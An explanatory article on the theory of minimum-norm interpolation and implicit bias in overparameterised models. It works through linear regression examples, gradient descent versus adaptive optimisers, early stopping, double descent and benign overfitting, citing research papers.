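# Do minimum-norm solutions generalise better in overparameterised neural networks?

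## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network with more parameters (adjustable numbers) than it needs to fit its training data can usually fit those data exactly, and in infinitely many ways. The minimum-norm solution is the exact fit whose parameters have the smallest overall size. Researchers have suspected since the 1990s that networks with small parameters predict new data better. Since 2014 they have also discussed a stronger idea, that ordinary training moves toward small parameters without any instruction to do so. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (2026) still lists this as one influential explanation of why large networks predict as well as they do. The explanation combines several claims that can be true or false separately.

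### Training and test error

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The most common such function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are the network's parameters, and $w$ denotes the full list of them.

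Training begins from random weights and a set of examples with known answers. A loss function $L(w)$ measures how far the network's outputs lie from those answers. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and takes a step downhill,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version most people use, estimates the slope from a small batch of examples each time.

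The training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and the test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error, so it equals the test error when the network fits its training data exactly.

Most experiments on this question use three sets of small labelled images. MNIST has handwritten digits in ten classes, each image 784 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 also has 50,000 training images but spreads them over 100 classes, according to TIB's catalogue entry *CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100* (2024).

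### Why there are many exact fits

Suppose a model with two weights predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example has input $(1, 2)$ and answer 5. Every pair of weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fits the example exactly, including $(1,2)$, $(5,0)$ and $(7,-1)$. For a new input $(1,0)$, these three pairs predict 1, 5 and 7, and the training data give no reason to prefer one prediction over the others.

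To fit $n$ examples exactly, a linear model with $d$ weights must solve $Xw = y$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ lists the answers. If $d$ exceeds $n$ and no input is a linear combination of the others, there are infinitely many solutions, because adding any vector $v$ with $Xv = 0$ to one solution gives another. The same counting applies to networks, although they are not linear in their weights. *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) describes the zero-error settings of a network with $W$ weights and $p$ examples as a valley in the error surface, of dimension at least $W - p$. The valley is flat in a linear model but probably curved in a network, which may also have several valleys that do not connect.

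The norm ranks the points in the valley by size. Unless another is named, it means the Euclidean length of the weight vector, $\|w\| = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. The three fits above have norms of about 2.24, 5 and 7.07, and $(1,2)$ has the smallest norm of any exact fit. The smallest fit depends on which norm is used. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, it is $(0, 2.5)$, which predicts 0 for the new input. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) defines the minimum-norm interpolant relative to a chosen norm.

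### Why classical statistics expected exact fits to predict badly

In the textbook picture, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model's capacity increases. Capacity is the model's flexibility to fit arbitrary data. A model with too little misses real patterns, and one with too much also fits random quirks of the sample. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's claim that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

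Theorems support this picture, and *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains them plainly for philosophers. If a class of models has finite capacity, then with enough data the training error of every model in the class is probably close to its true error, and the guarantee tightens as the capacity shrinks. No such guarantee covers a model that fits noisy data exactly. Suppose the labels are noisy enough that even the best possible predictor errs on 10% of new cases. A model that fits its training data perfectly then has a training error of zero but a true error of at least 10%, and more data will not close that gap.

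### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether limited capacity could explain why real networks generalise. They replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained standard networks on the result without changing the training settings. Because the new labels are unrelated to the images, a network can fit them only by memorising.

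Zhang and colleagues found that the networks could memorise random labels. A small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, with 1,649,402 parameters reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training images and 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Trained on the true labels, also without any penalty, the same network reached 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. A plainer network with three hidden layers of 512 units also fitted the random labels perfectly. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the labels, the test error rose steadily towards 90% while the training error stayed at zero.

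They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any outputs on $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, that is roughly 103,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in the Inception network.

The two Inception runs share an architecture, a parameter count, a training procedure and a training error, yet their generalisation gaps are about 14 and 90 percentage points. Capacity is the same in both, so it cannot explain the difference on its own. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that training cannot be limited to a small part of what the architecture can express, because the random labels would then have shown up as training error. The classical theorems remain true, but large networks do not meet their conditions. The experiment leaves open an explanation based on some property of the particular weights that training finds. The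 norm is one candidate, since it can differ between the two runs.

Training from different starting weights can lead to different exact fits. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks from different random starting weights on the same randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The networks' predictions came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, the predictions grew more confident and disagreed more, with accuracy near chance. Twenty networks trained on the true labels disagreed little. How much the starting weights matter therefore depends on whether the data contain a pattern.

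### The proposal that training itself controls a norm

Two years before the random-label paper, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) found the same puzzle by varying network size in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. They trained networks with one hidden layer and no penalty, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 100 pixels. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling as they added more, even when the network had more parameters than training examples. They also saw no significant overfitting when they randomised 5% of the labels in smaller samples.

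In 2014, Neyshabur and colleagues reasoned that most of the zero-error settings of a large network would predict terribly, so training must be finding unusually good ones. They guessed that it was "implicitly biasing us toward low-norm models". This would explain why width helps, because a wider network has more exact fits and the smallest of them can have a lower norm. Belkin and colleagues later illustrated this with ten data points on a line. A model built from 40 random ReLU units fitted them with a coefficient norm of about 695, after scaling for the number of units. With 4,000 units, the norm was about 159 and the curve was visibly smoother. The 2014 evidence was indirect. It established that something other than the number of weights was limiting overfitting, but Neyshabur and colleagues granted that they did not know what the hidden measure of complexity was.

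The idea that small weights are good in themselves is older. In 1996 Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, proved a bound for networks of smooth units in which the absolute weights feeding each unit sum to at most $A$. With $\ell$ layers, $n$ inputs and $m$ examples, the chance of misclassifying a new case exceeds an error estimate taken from the training data by at most something of the order of

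$$(cA)^{\ell(\ell+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{m}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The number of weights does not appear. But this is an upper limit, and a network with larger weights may sit well below its own limit, so the theorem does not rank two exact fits by their norms.

### Explicit penalties and implicit bias

Bartlett took the result as support for a habit practitioners already had, that of charging for large weights during training. With an explicit norm penalty the training objective becomes

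$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price. The slope of the added term is $\lambda w$, so a gradient step on the new objective is

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\nabla L(w).$$

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same small fraction at each step, then applies the usual update. Under plain SGD, this is equivalent to adding the penalty to the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the two are not equivalent under Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the step for each weight by the size of its past gradients. Adam also rescales the penalty's gradient, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the rest, and no choice of $\lambda$ restores the equivalence.

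Implicit bias, or implicit regularisation, is a preference for certain solutions that arises without an explicit penalty. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) traces it to the training algorithm, the initialisation, the parameterisation and the path training follows. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate it by looking for a penalty that, if added, would reproduce what training does without it. They note that rigorous analysis has mostly been limited to simple settings, such as shallow or linear networks.

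An explicit penalty of any fixed strength gives up some fit in exchange for smaller weights, whereas an implicit bias can select among perfect fits. This difference disappears as the penalty's strength goes to zero. Krogh and Hertz showed that an infinitesimal weight decay moves the weights along the valley of perfect fits to the point of smallest norm.

### Three claims

Two claims together would explain why networks trained without a penalty predict well. The selection claim is that this training ends at or near a minimum-norm interpolating solution. The merit claim is that, among interpolating solutions, those with smaller norm have lower test error. A third claim, the penalty claim, comes from practice and holds that pushing the norm lower with an explicit penalty lowers test error, and does so because the norm is lower.

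The selection claim concerns optimisation, and theorists can prove versions of it. The qualifier "at or near" is needed because, for one family of small ReLU networks, *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves that training from very small weights ends, with high probability, within a constant factor of the smallest possible norm but does not reach it. The merit claim depends on how the data are generated. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects an individual model's low norm to good prediction, as the classical theorems do for whole classes. Krogh and Hertz had already conceded that, for non-linear networks, one cannot prove in general that the smallest solution in the valley is the best choice.

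The two-weight model shows how the claims differ. Suppose the true rule is $(1,2)$. Gradient descent from zero moves only along the direction of the training input and stops at exactly $(1,2)$, so selection and merit both hold. A weak penalty changes almost nothing because training has already found the small weights. A strong penalty makes the model worse, since at $\lambda = 5$ the weights shrink to $(0.5, 1)$ and the model predicts 2.5 instead of 5 on its training example. Someone who saw only the penalty experiment might wrongly conclude that norm is irrelevant.

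If the same training starts from $(6,-3)$, it stops at $(7,-1)$, which fits the data exactly but is more than three times as long as the smallest exact fit and predicts poorly. Selection fails because training doesn't reach the smallest fit, but merit still holds because that fit predicts better. In this case, a small weight decay slowly removes the $(6,-3)$ left over from the starting point and leaves the weights close to $(1,2)$.

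If the true rule is instead $(5,0)$, the second input is irrelevant, but training from zero still ends at $(1,2)$. Selection holds and merit fails, because the longer vector $(5,0)$ predicts perfectly. The problem also arises beyond two dimensions. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) proves that changing which norm is minimised can switch the outcome between exact recovery of the true rule and trivial error, even though every minimiser fits the data exactly.

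One observation often cited against the merit claim is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang and colleagues found that the minimum-norm linear fit to MNIST had a norm of about 220 on raw pixels and about 390 after a wavelet transform that halved the test error. These fits use different representations of the images, whereas the merit claim ranks exact fits within one representation. The result does show that norms are of little use for comparing different models.

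A penalty can also help for reasons unrelated to which exact fit is best. Suppose the true rule is $(0.8, 1.6)$, so the right answer to the training example is 4, but it was recorded as 5. With $\lambda = 1.25$ the penalised solution is exactly $(0.8, 1.6)$. It recovers the true rule by not fitting the error, which Krogh and Hertz identified as a separate benefit of weight decay. It is therefore no longer an interpolating solution. Many modern networks also have layers whose weights can all be halved without changing any output. Weight decay shrinks such a layer, so each later training step turns its weights through a larger angle. Suppose this improves the test error. Halving the finished weights would lower the norm again without changing the test error, so the improvement would not come from the lower norm itself.

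## Which solution gradient descent picks in linear regression

For a linear model trained on squared error, gradient descent that starts from zero provably selects the minimum-norm solution among those that fit the data exactly. The proof needs little more than Pythagoras's theorem. Changing the starting point, the units of the inputs or the optimiser can lead to a different exact fit.

### The smallest exact fit

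As before, an exact fit solves $Xw = y$, the model has more weights than examples, and no input is a linear combination of the others. The loss is $L(w) = \tfrac12\|Xw - y\|^2$. Any weight vector splits into two perpendicular parts,

$$w = X^\top a + v, \qquad Xv = 0.$$

The first part is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so it lies in their span. The second part, $v$, is perpendicular to every training input and has no effect on any training prediction. The weights fit the data exactly when $XX^\top a = y$. Since no input is a combination of the others, $XX^\top$ has an inverse and only one $a$ will do. Every exact fit therefore contains the same first part,

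$$w^* = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y,$$

and two exact fits can differ only in $v$. Because the parts are perpendicular, $\|w\|^2 = \|w^*\|^2 + \|v\|^2$, which is smallest when $v = 0$. So $w^*$ is the minimum-norm solution, and it is also the only exact fit that lies in the span of the training inputs.

### Why training from zero reaches it

Gradient descent on this loss repeats the step

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta X^\top (Xw_k - y).$$

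Whatever the current errors $Xw_k - y$ happen to be, the step is a weighted sum of training inputs. It can change $a$ but never $v$. A run that starts at zero has $v = 0$ at the start and at every later step, so if it reaches an exact fit at all, that fit is $w^*$. It does reach one. Each step multiplies the vector of errors by $I - \eta XX^\top$, which shrinks the errors to zero provided $\eta$ is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $XX^\top$. Shah, Kyrillidis and Sanghavi (2019), in *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems*, write out every step of the path:

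$$w_k = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}\left(I - (I - \eta XX^\top)^k\right) y.$$

The two-weight example has the single equation $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. Here $X = (1, 2)$ and $XX^\top = 5$, so $w^* = (1,2)\cdot\tfrac{5}{5} = (1,2)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, gradient descent from $(0,0)$ moves to $(0.5, 1)$, then $(0.75, 1.5)$, then $(0.875, 1.75)$. Each step halves the remaining distance to $(1,2)$.

The weights come out small because gradient descent starts at zero and each update is a linear combination of the training inputs. The updates include no penalty on the size of the weights.

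The argument requires only that the weights stay in the span of the training inputs, so it also applies to many other algorithms. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, extend it to SGD, momentum methods and the conjugate gradient method, which stay in the span because they combine gradients and earlier iterates. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, prove the result for any loss that has a single finite minimum at the right answer, and find that step size, momentum and batch size don't affect the solution as long as the run converges. The result doesn't cover typical classification losses, which have no finite minimum and make the weights grow without limit. Gradient clipping, which shortens any step that exceeds a set length, doesn't affect the solution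 either, because it keeps the step's direction. Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026), in *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime*, prove this for a class of such rules.

### Starting somewhere else

If gradient descent starts at $w_0$, and $v_0$ is the part of $w_0$ perpendicular to the training inputs, then training leaves $v_0$ unchanged and converges to $w^* + v_0$. This is the exact fit closest to the starting point, which is how Gunasekar and colleagues state the theorem. In the example, the vector $(2,-1)$ is perpendicular to the input $(1,2)$. A run that starts there moves through $(2.5, 0)$ and $(2.75, 0.5)$ and converges to $(3,1) = (1,2) + (2,-1)$. For the new input $(1,0)$ it predicts 3 instead of 1, and more training does not help because the training error is already zero.

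Networks start from random weights, not zero, so the part of the starting weights that training cannot change matters for them too. The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer and no non-linear function, whose output is a product of two weight matrices. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (Min, Tarmoun and colleagues, 2021) shows that the part of the first-layer weights outside the span of the data never changes. This fixed part can still affect predictions, because it is multiplied by the second layer, which does change. If it starts out orthogonal to the other weights, it stays orthogonal and contributes nothing to the product, and the network ends at the minimum-norm solution. Random starting weights of a suitable scale nearly meet this condition in a wide network, and the paper bounds how far the trained network then lies from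 the minimum-norm solution.

Nonnenmacher, Reeb and Steinwart (2020), in *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?*, find the same leftover term in very wide ReLU networks. During training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model whose features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, taken at their starting values. After training on squared error, its output is the minimum-norm interpolant in those features plus a term that comes only from the perpendicular part of the starting weights. This term is zero on the training inputs but generally not on new ones, where it usually adds error because it does not depend on the labels. With zero starting biases and $L$ layers, it grows like $\sigma^L$, where $\sigma$ is the scale of the starting weights. When they trained networks to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST, networks with the same tiny training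 error differed considerably on test images depending on the starting scale. They suggest retraining from the same random draw at smaller and smaller scales until the error on held-out data stops falling.

### Changing the units of a feature

Suppose someone records the second feature in different units, so that every value of it is ten times larger. The training example becomes $(1, 20)$ with answer 5, and the minimum-norm solution becomes

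$$(1, 20)\cdot\tfrac{5}{401} \approx (0.012,\ 0.249).$$

Multiplying the second weight by ten converts it back to the original scale and gives weights of about $(0.01, 2.49)$. The data contain the same information and gradient descent still starts from zero, but the prediction for $(1,0)$ has dropped from 1 to about 0.01.

In the original units, the new run minimises $w_1^2 + w_2^2/100$ instead of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. A large feature needs only a small weight to do the same work, so the fit leans on it. For a general factor $c$ the answer in the original units is

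$$\left(\frac{5}{1+4c^2},\ \frac{10c^2}{1+4c^2}\right),$$

which runs from nearly $(5,0)$ for tiny $c$ to nearly $(0,2.5)$ for large $c$. Every exact fit with two positive weights is the minimum-norm solution for some choice of units. If the true rule is $(5,0)$, the case in which merit failed, dividing the second feature by ten brings the answer to about $(4.81, 0.10)$.

A claim about which solution gradient descent picks is therefore meaningful only for a given choice of features and scales. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats any statement about an optimiser's implicit bias as incomplete unless it specifies the parameterisation and normalisation. People often rescale each feature to the same spread before fitting, which is a sensible default but also a choice about which exact fit to prefer.

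### Why AdaGrad and Adam end elsewhere

Multiplying the second feature by ten has the same effect as making the steps along the second weight 100 times longer. Adaptive optimisers also change the relative lengths of the steps, but they compute the factors during training. AdaGrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients. Adam uses an exponential moving average of the squared gradients instead of the sum, and adds momentum.

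In the original example, the first gradient from zero is $(-5, -10)$. AdaGrad divides its two entries by 5 and 10, so both weights take the same step. Later gradients are also multiples of $(1,2)$, so the weights stay equal and stop where $3w = 5$, at about $(1.67, 1.67)$. This point is outside the span of the input $(1,2)$. Its Euclidean norm is about 2.36, against 2.24 for $(1,2)$, but its largest weight is smaller than that of any other exact fit. AdaGrad therefore also picks a minimum-norm solution here, but for the max norm instead of the Euclidean norm.

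Wilson and colleagues prove a more general version. Let $\operatorname{sign}(X^\top y)$ be the vector that replaces each entry of $X^\top y$ with its sign. If some multiple of that vector fits the data exactly, then AdaGrad, Adam and RMSProp all converge to that multiple when started from zero. This condition always holds for a single training example with no zero entries, but is a strong requirement for larger data sets. Shah and colleagues prove that adaptive methods with small enough steps still fit the training data when the condition fails, but they could not find a closed form for the end point. Whether gradient descent's end point or the adaptive method's predicts better depends on the data.

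The step size doesn't affect which exact fit gradient descent reaches, but it can for other methods. Gunasekar and colleagues take almost the same toy problem, an input $(1,2)$ with answer 1, and train with natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to the current weights. Different step sizes lead to different exact fits. Ghane and colleagues find the same dependence numerically for a simplified version of Adam. They also show that, under their conditions, such a method travels at most a constant times as far from its start as gradient descent would. A model that begins close to an exact fit, as in fine-tuning, therefore ends close to it with either method.

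Adam is harder to analyse, so *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) studies sign gradient descent instead, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. On the single equation, this again gives equal weights, ending at $(1.67, 1.67)$, provided the step sizes shrink to zero but add up to infinity.

Nonnenmacher and colleagues extend the comparison to wide networks. They find that when all gradients point the same way, as happens with one training example, AdaGrad takes the network to the minimum-norm interpolant for a reweighted set of features. With a suitable reweighting, any exact fit that is linear in the features could be the end point. They propose smaller starting weights to suppress the part of the solution left over from initialisation, but this does not change the optimiser's effect.

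### Stopping early

The theorem describes the limit of training. A run that stops sooner has not yet fitted the data, and its weights are typically smaller than $w^*$. In the single-equation example, the stopped weights equal the solution of a problem with a squared-norm penalty, which is called ridge regression when the model is linear. Ridge regression gives $\tfrac{5}{5+\lambda}(1,2)$, and gradient descent with $\eta = 0.1$ gives $(1 - 2^{-k})(1,2)$ after $k$ steps. The two agree when $\lambda = 5/(2^k - 1)$.

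| Steps | Weights | Equivalent penalty $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 5 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.5) | 1.67 |
| 3 | (0.875, 1.75) | 0.71 |
| 10 | (0.999, 1.998) | 0.005 |

Each additional step acts like a weaker penalty, and the penalty vanishes as training continues.

With more than one example the match becomes looser. The data vary more in some directions than in others, and the eigenvalues $s$ of $X^\top X$ measure how much. Along a direction with eigenvalue $s$, gradient descent has learned the fraction $1 - (1-\eta s)^k$ of the final answer after $k$ steps, while ridge regression learns $s/(s+\lambda)$. Setting these equal gives

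$$\lambda_k(s) = \frac{s}{(1-\eta s)^{-k} - 1},$$

a different penalty for each direction. With $\eta = 0.1$ and ten steps, a direction with $s = 5$ pays 0.005 and a direction with $s = 0.5$ pays about 0.75, roughly 150 times as much. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, prove that every iterate from zero is the exact minimiser of the squared error plus a quadratic penalty of this kind, provided the step size is below the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue. No single $\lambda$ reproduces it. The rule $\lambda = 1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate, comes close. For any set of inputs and any stopping time, the expected squared error of the stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression under this rule. When both methods use their best settings, and the true weights have no preferred direction,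 the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22.

Two recent results favour different methods, mostly because one ignores constant factors and the other analyses them. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that early-stopped gradient descent is never worse than ridge regression by more than a constant factor, while ridge can be worse by a factor that grows with the sample size, even with the best $\lambda$. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025), which analyses the constant factors, concludes that the best explicit penalty can be nearly as accurate as possible where the best early stopping cannot. The learned fractions suggest that ridge does worse in strong directions. In a direction with $ts = 10$, ridge at $\lambda = 1/t$ leaves 9% of the answer unlearned and gradient descent leaves less than 0.01%.

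The resemblance between gradient descent and penalised regression extends beyond squared error. Wu and colleagues report that, for every smooth convex loss, the path of gradient descent and the path of penalised solutions stay within 45 degrees of each other, and their norms differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) makes similar comparisons for optimisers with other geometries, each with its own corresponding penalty.

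### Estimating the penalty from a trained model

For a real network nobody can work out the equivalent penalty by hand, so Rudoler and colleagues estimate it. They suppose that the trained weights minimise the loss plus some unknown penalty $R$. At a minimum the two slopes cancel, so the slope of $R$ must equal the slope of the loss with its sign reversed. The slope of the loss is easy to compute. They then choose a family of penalties, such as $\lambda\|w\|^2$ with unknown $\lambda$, and find the member whose slope matches best. They call this gradient matching. Their measure of fit is

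$$R^2_{\text{grad}} = 1 - \frac{\|\nabla L + \nabla R\|^2}{\|\nabla L\|^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the fitted penalty is no better than none. As a check, they trained small ReLU networks with known penalties and recovered intermediate strengths accurately. Very weak penalties left too little signal, and very strong ones pushed so many weights near zero that the method could not tell one type of penalty from another.

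Rudoler and colleagues compared early stopping with Ali and colleagues' formula. They generated 1,000 noisy examples with ten features each and trained a linear model from zero. The penalty in the formula is a symmetric ten-by-ten matrix with 55 free entries, but one trained model gives only ten equations. So they trained models on many data sets with the same inputs and new answers, stopped them all at the same step, and pooled the equations, which recovered the predicted matrix. When they fitted a single $\lambda$ instead, it fell towards zero over training, closely matching the theory.

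They also fitted a simplified penalty from one model, with only a separate strength for each weight. This penalty did not match the predicted matrix, but training to the end with it gave exactly the weights of the early-stopped model. A penalty can therefore reproduce a trained model without describing how training works.

With more examples than features, this regression has only one best fit, so the experiment tests early stopping rather than the choice among exact fits. The method would also be poorly suited to studying that choice, because the slope of the squared error is zero at an exact fit, which leaves nothing to match. It would return $\lambda = 0$ at both $(1,2)$ and $(3,1)$, although only one of them has the minimum norm. Rudoler and colleagues' second version compares each training step with the slope of the loss, but plain full-batch gradient descent follows that slope exactly,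 so there is no discrepancy to fit.

The test on dropout was less successful. Dropout switches off random hidden units at each training step, and theorists have shown that in linear models it acts much like a squared-norm penalty adapted to the data. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 ReLU networks on MNIST, with eight dropout rates from 0 to 0.5, and fitted a single $\lambda$ to each. In the narrower networks $\lambda$ rose at high dropout rates, as expected if more dropout means more shrinkage. In wider networks $\lambda$ was mostly smaller and flat or falling. The $R^2_{\text{grad}}$ values were low throughout, so the squared norm accounts for only a small part of the slope.

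They then took ten networks trained with a dropout rate of 0.3, restarted each from its original random weights, and replaced dropout with the fitted penalty. Median test accuracy was 98.345% with dropout, 97.86% with neither dropout nor penalty, and 97.85% with the penalty. Each penalised network did worse than its dropout counterpart, and the two networks in a pair classified a median of 1.655% of test images differently. The fitted values of $\lambda$ were around one billionth, too small to have much effect. All these networks classified every training image correctly, so the slope of the loss was already close to zero when Rudoler and colleagues measured it.

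## When the minimum-norm linear solution predicts well and when it does not

The claim that minimum-norm solutions generalise better is easiest to test in linear models, where the minimum-norm exact fit has a formula and theorists can calculate its error on new data. Depending on how the data are generated, this fit can predict worse than a model that always predicts zero or nearly as well as the true rule.

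### Uncorrelated features

Suppose there are $n$ examples, each with $d$ features drawn independently with mean zero and variance one. Each answer is the output of a true rule $\beta$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The number of parameters per example is $\gamma = d/n$, and $r^2 = \|\beta\|^2$ measures the strength of the signal. The error of a fit $w$ is the average squared difference between its prediction and the true rule's prediction on a new input, which here equals $\|w - \beta\|^2$.

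Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, analyse this model as $n$ and $d$ grow together. For $\gamma > 1$, the error of the minimum-norm solution approaches

$$r^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right) + \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma - 1}.$$

The first term measures lost signal. The minimum-norm solution lies in the span of the training inputs, which covers only $n$ of the $d$ dimensions, so on average it misses a fraction $1 - 1/\gamma$ of the rule's squared length. The second term comes from fitting the noise. When $d$ is barely above $n$, the equations $Xw = y$ leave almost no freedom in choosing $w$, and the weights must be very large to reproduce the noise in every answer. With more features, the solution can fit the same noise with many small weights.

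For $r^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ the formula gives these values. The last column is the squared norm of the solution, which approaches $r^2/\gamma + \sigma^2/(\gamma-1)$.

| $\gamma$ | Lost signal | Fitted noise | Total error | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The minimum-norm exact fit does much worse than this at $\gamma = 1.1$ and barely better at $\gamma = 10$.

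The merit claim, however, compares exact fits to the same data. Every exact fit is the minimum-norm solution plus some $v$ perpendicular to the training inputs. If the true rule has no preferred direction, the data carry no information about its perpendicular part, and adding $v$ raises the expected error by exactly $\|v\|^2$. The merit claim therefore holds on average here, and in a strong form, because exact fits with smaller norms have lower expected error. For example, at $\gamma = 2$, gradient descent started from random weights of length 1 keeps about half of their squared length. Its expected error is 1.25, compared with 0.75 for the minimum-norm solution, and is worse than that of predicting zero.

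Among models of different sizes, a smaller norm does not always mean a smaller error. As $\gamma$ increases from 2 to 10, the squared norm falls from 0.75 to 0.13 while the error rises from 0.75 to 0.93.

### Double descent

With fewer parameters than examples, ordinary least squares gives the single best fit, and its error in this model is $\sigma^2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the error is 0.25 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 2.25 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Beyond 1, the error falls because the fitted-noise term shrinks. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2018, after finding it in neural networks and random forests. In their version, test error first follows the textbook U-shape, peaks where the model can only just fit the data, and then falls again.

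When the signal is stronger than the noise, the second descent ends at $\gamma = r/(r - \sigma)$, which is 2 in the example, and the error then rises towards 1. When the noise is at least as strong as the signal, the error falls towards 1 from above, so the minimum-norm solution never has a lower error than predicting zero. In both cases a small model has the lowest error. The model with uncorrelated features therefore reproduces the peak and the second descent, but not the finding that very large networks predict best.

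Hastie and colleagues get closer to that finding by changing the data. In one variant, the model lacks some of the features that matter. Adding features then reduces the part of the rule it cannot express, so the lowest error can lie beyond $\gamma = 1$. In the other, each feature is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables that determine the answer, so each added feature gives more information about them. In natural settings, the error then keeps falling as $\gamma$ grows.

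### Fitting noise without harm

In the hidden-variable case, the minimum-norm solution predicts well because the data vary much more in some directions than in others. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out how unequal these variances have to be. It calls overfitting benign when the minimum-norm solution fits the noisy training data exactly and its error still approaches that of the true rule.

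Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their main directions. Let $T_k = \lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots$ be the total variance left after the first $k$ directions. The theorem uses two measures of how many directions remain, which the authors call effective ranks:

$$r_k = \frac{T_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{T_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \dots}.$$

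If the remaining variances are all equal, both measures are just the number of remaining directions. If a few of them dominate, both are smaller. Now let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant $b$ times $n$. Up to constant factors, the error from fitting noise is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The error from lost signal goes to zero if $r_0/n$ does. Overfitting is benign when all three ratios, $r_0/n$, $k^*/n$ and $n/R_{k^*}$, go to zero. This means the total variance must be small compared with the number of examples, and there must be few strong directions and far more weak ones than examples. Uncorrelated features don't meet the first condition because $r_0/n$ equals $\gamma$, which is above 1 for any model with more parameters than examples.

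Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 strong features of variance 1 and 100,000 weak features of variance 0.0001, and the true rule uses only the strong features. Then $r_0 = 20$, $k^* = 10$ for any $b$ up to 100, and $R_{k^*} = 100{,}000$, so the three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01.

The weak features have a total variance of 10, so they add about 10 to each diagonal entry of $XX^\top$ and very little elsewhere, which is almost the same change as a ridge penalty with $\lambda = 10$. The strong weights are therefore close to those from ridge regression on the strong features alone, and about 1% too small. The weak weights fit the rest of each training answer, including nearly all the noise. On a new input they add only about $0.01\sigma^2$ to the error, because its weak features are small and unrelated to those of the training inputs. Noise in the strong weights adds about as much again.

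This depends on which features determine the answers. If the answers depended on the weak features, the same minimum-norm solution would treat most of that signal as noise and lose it.

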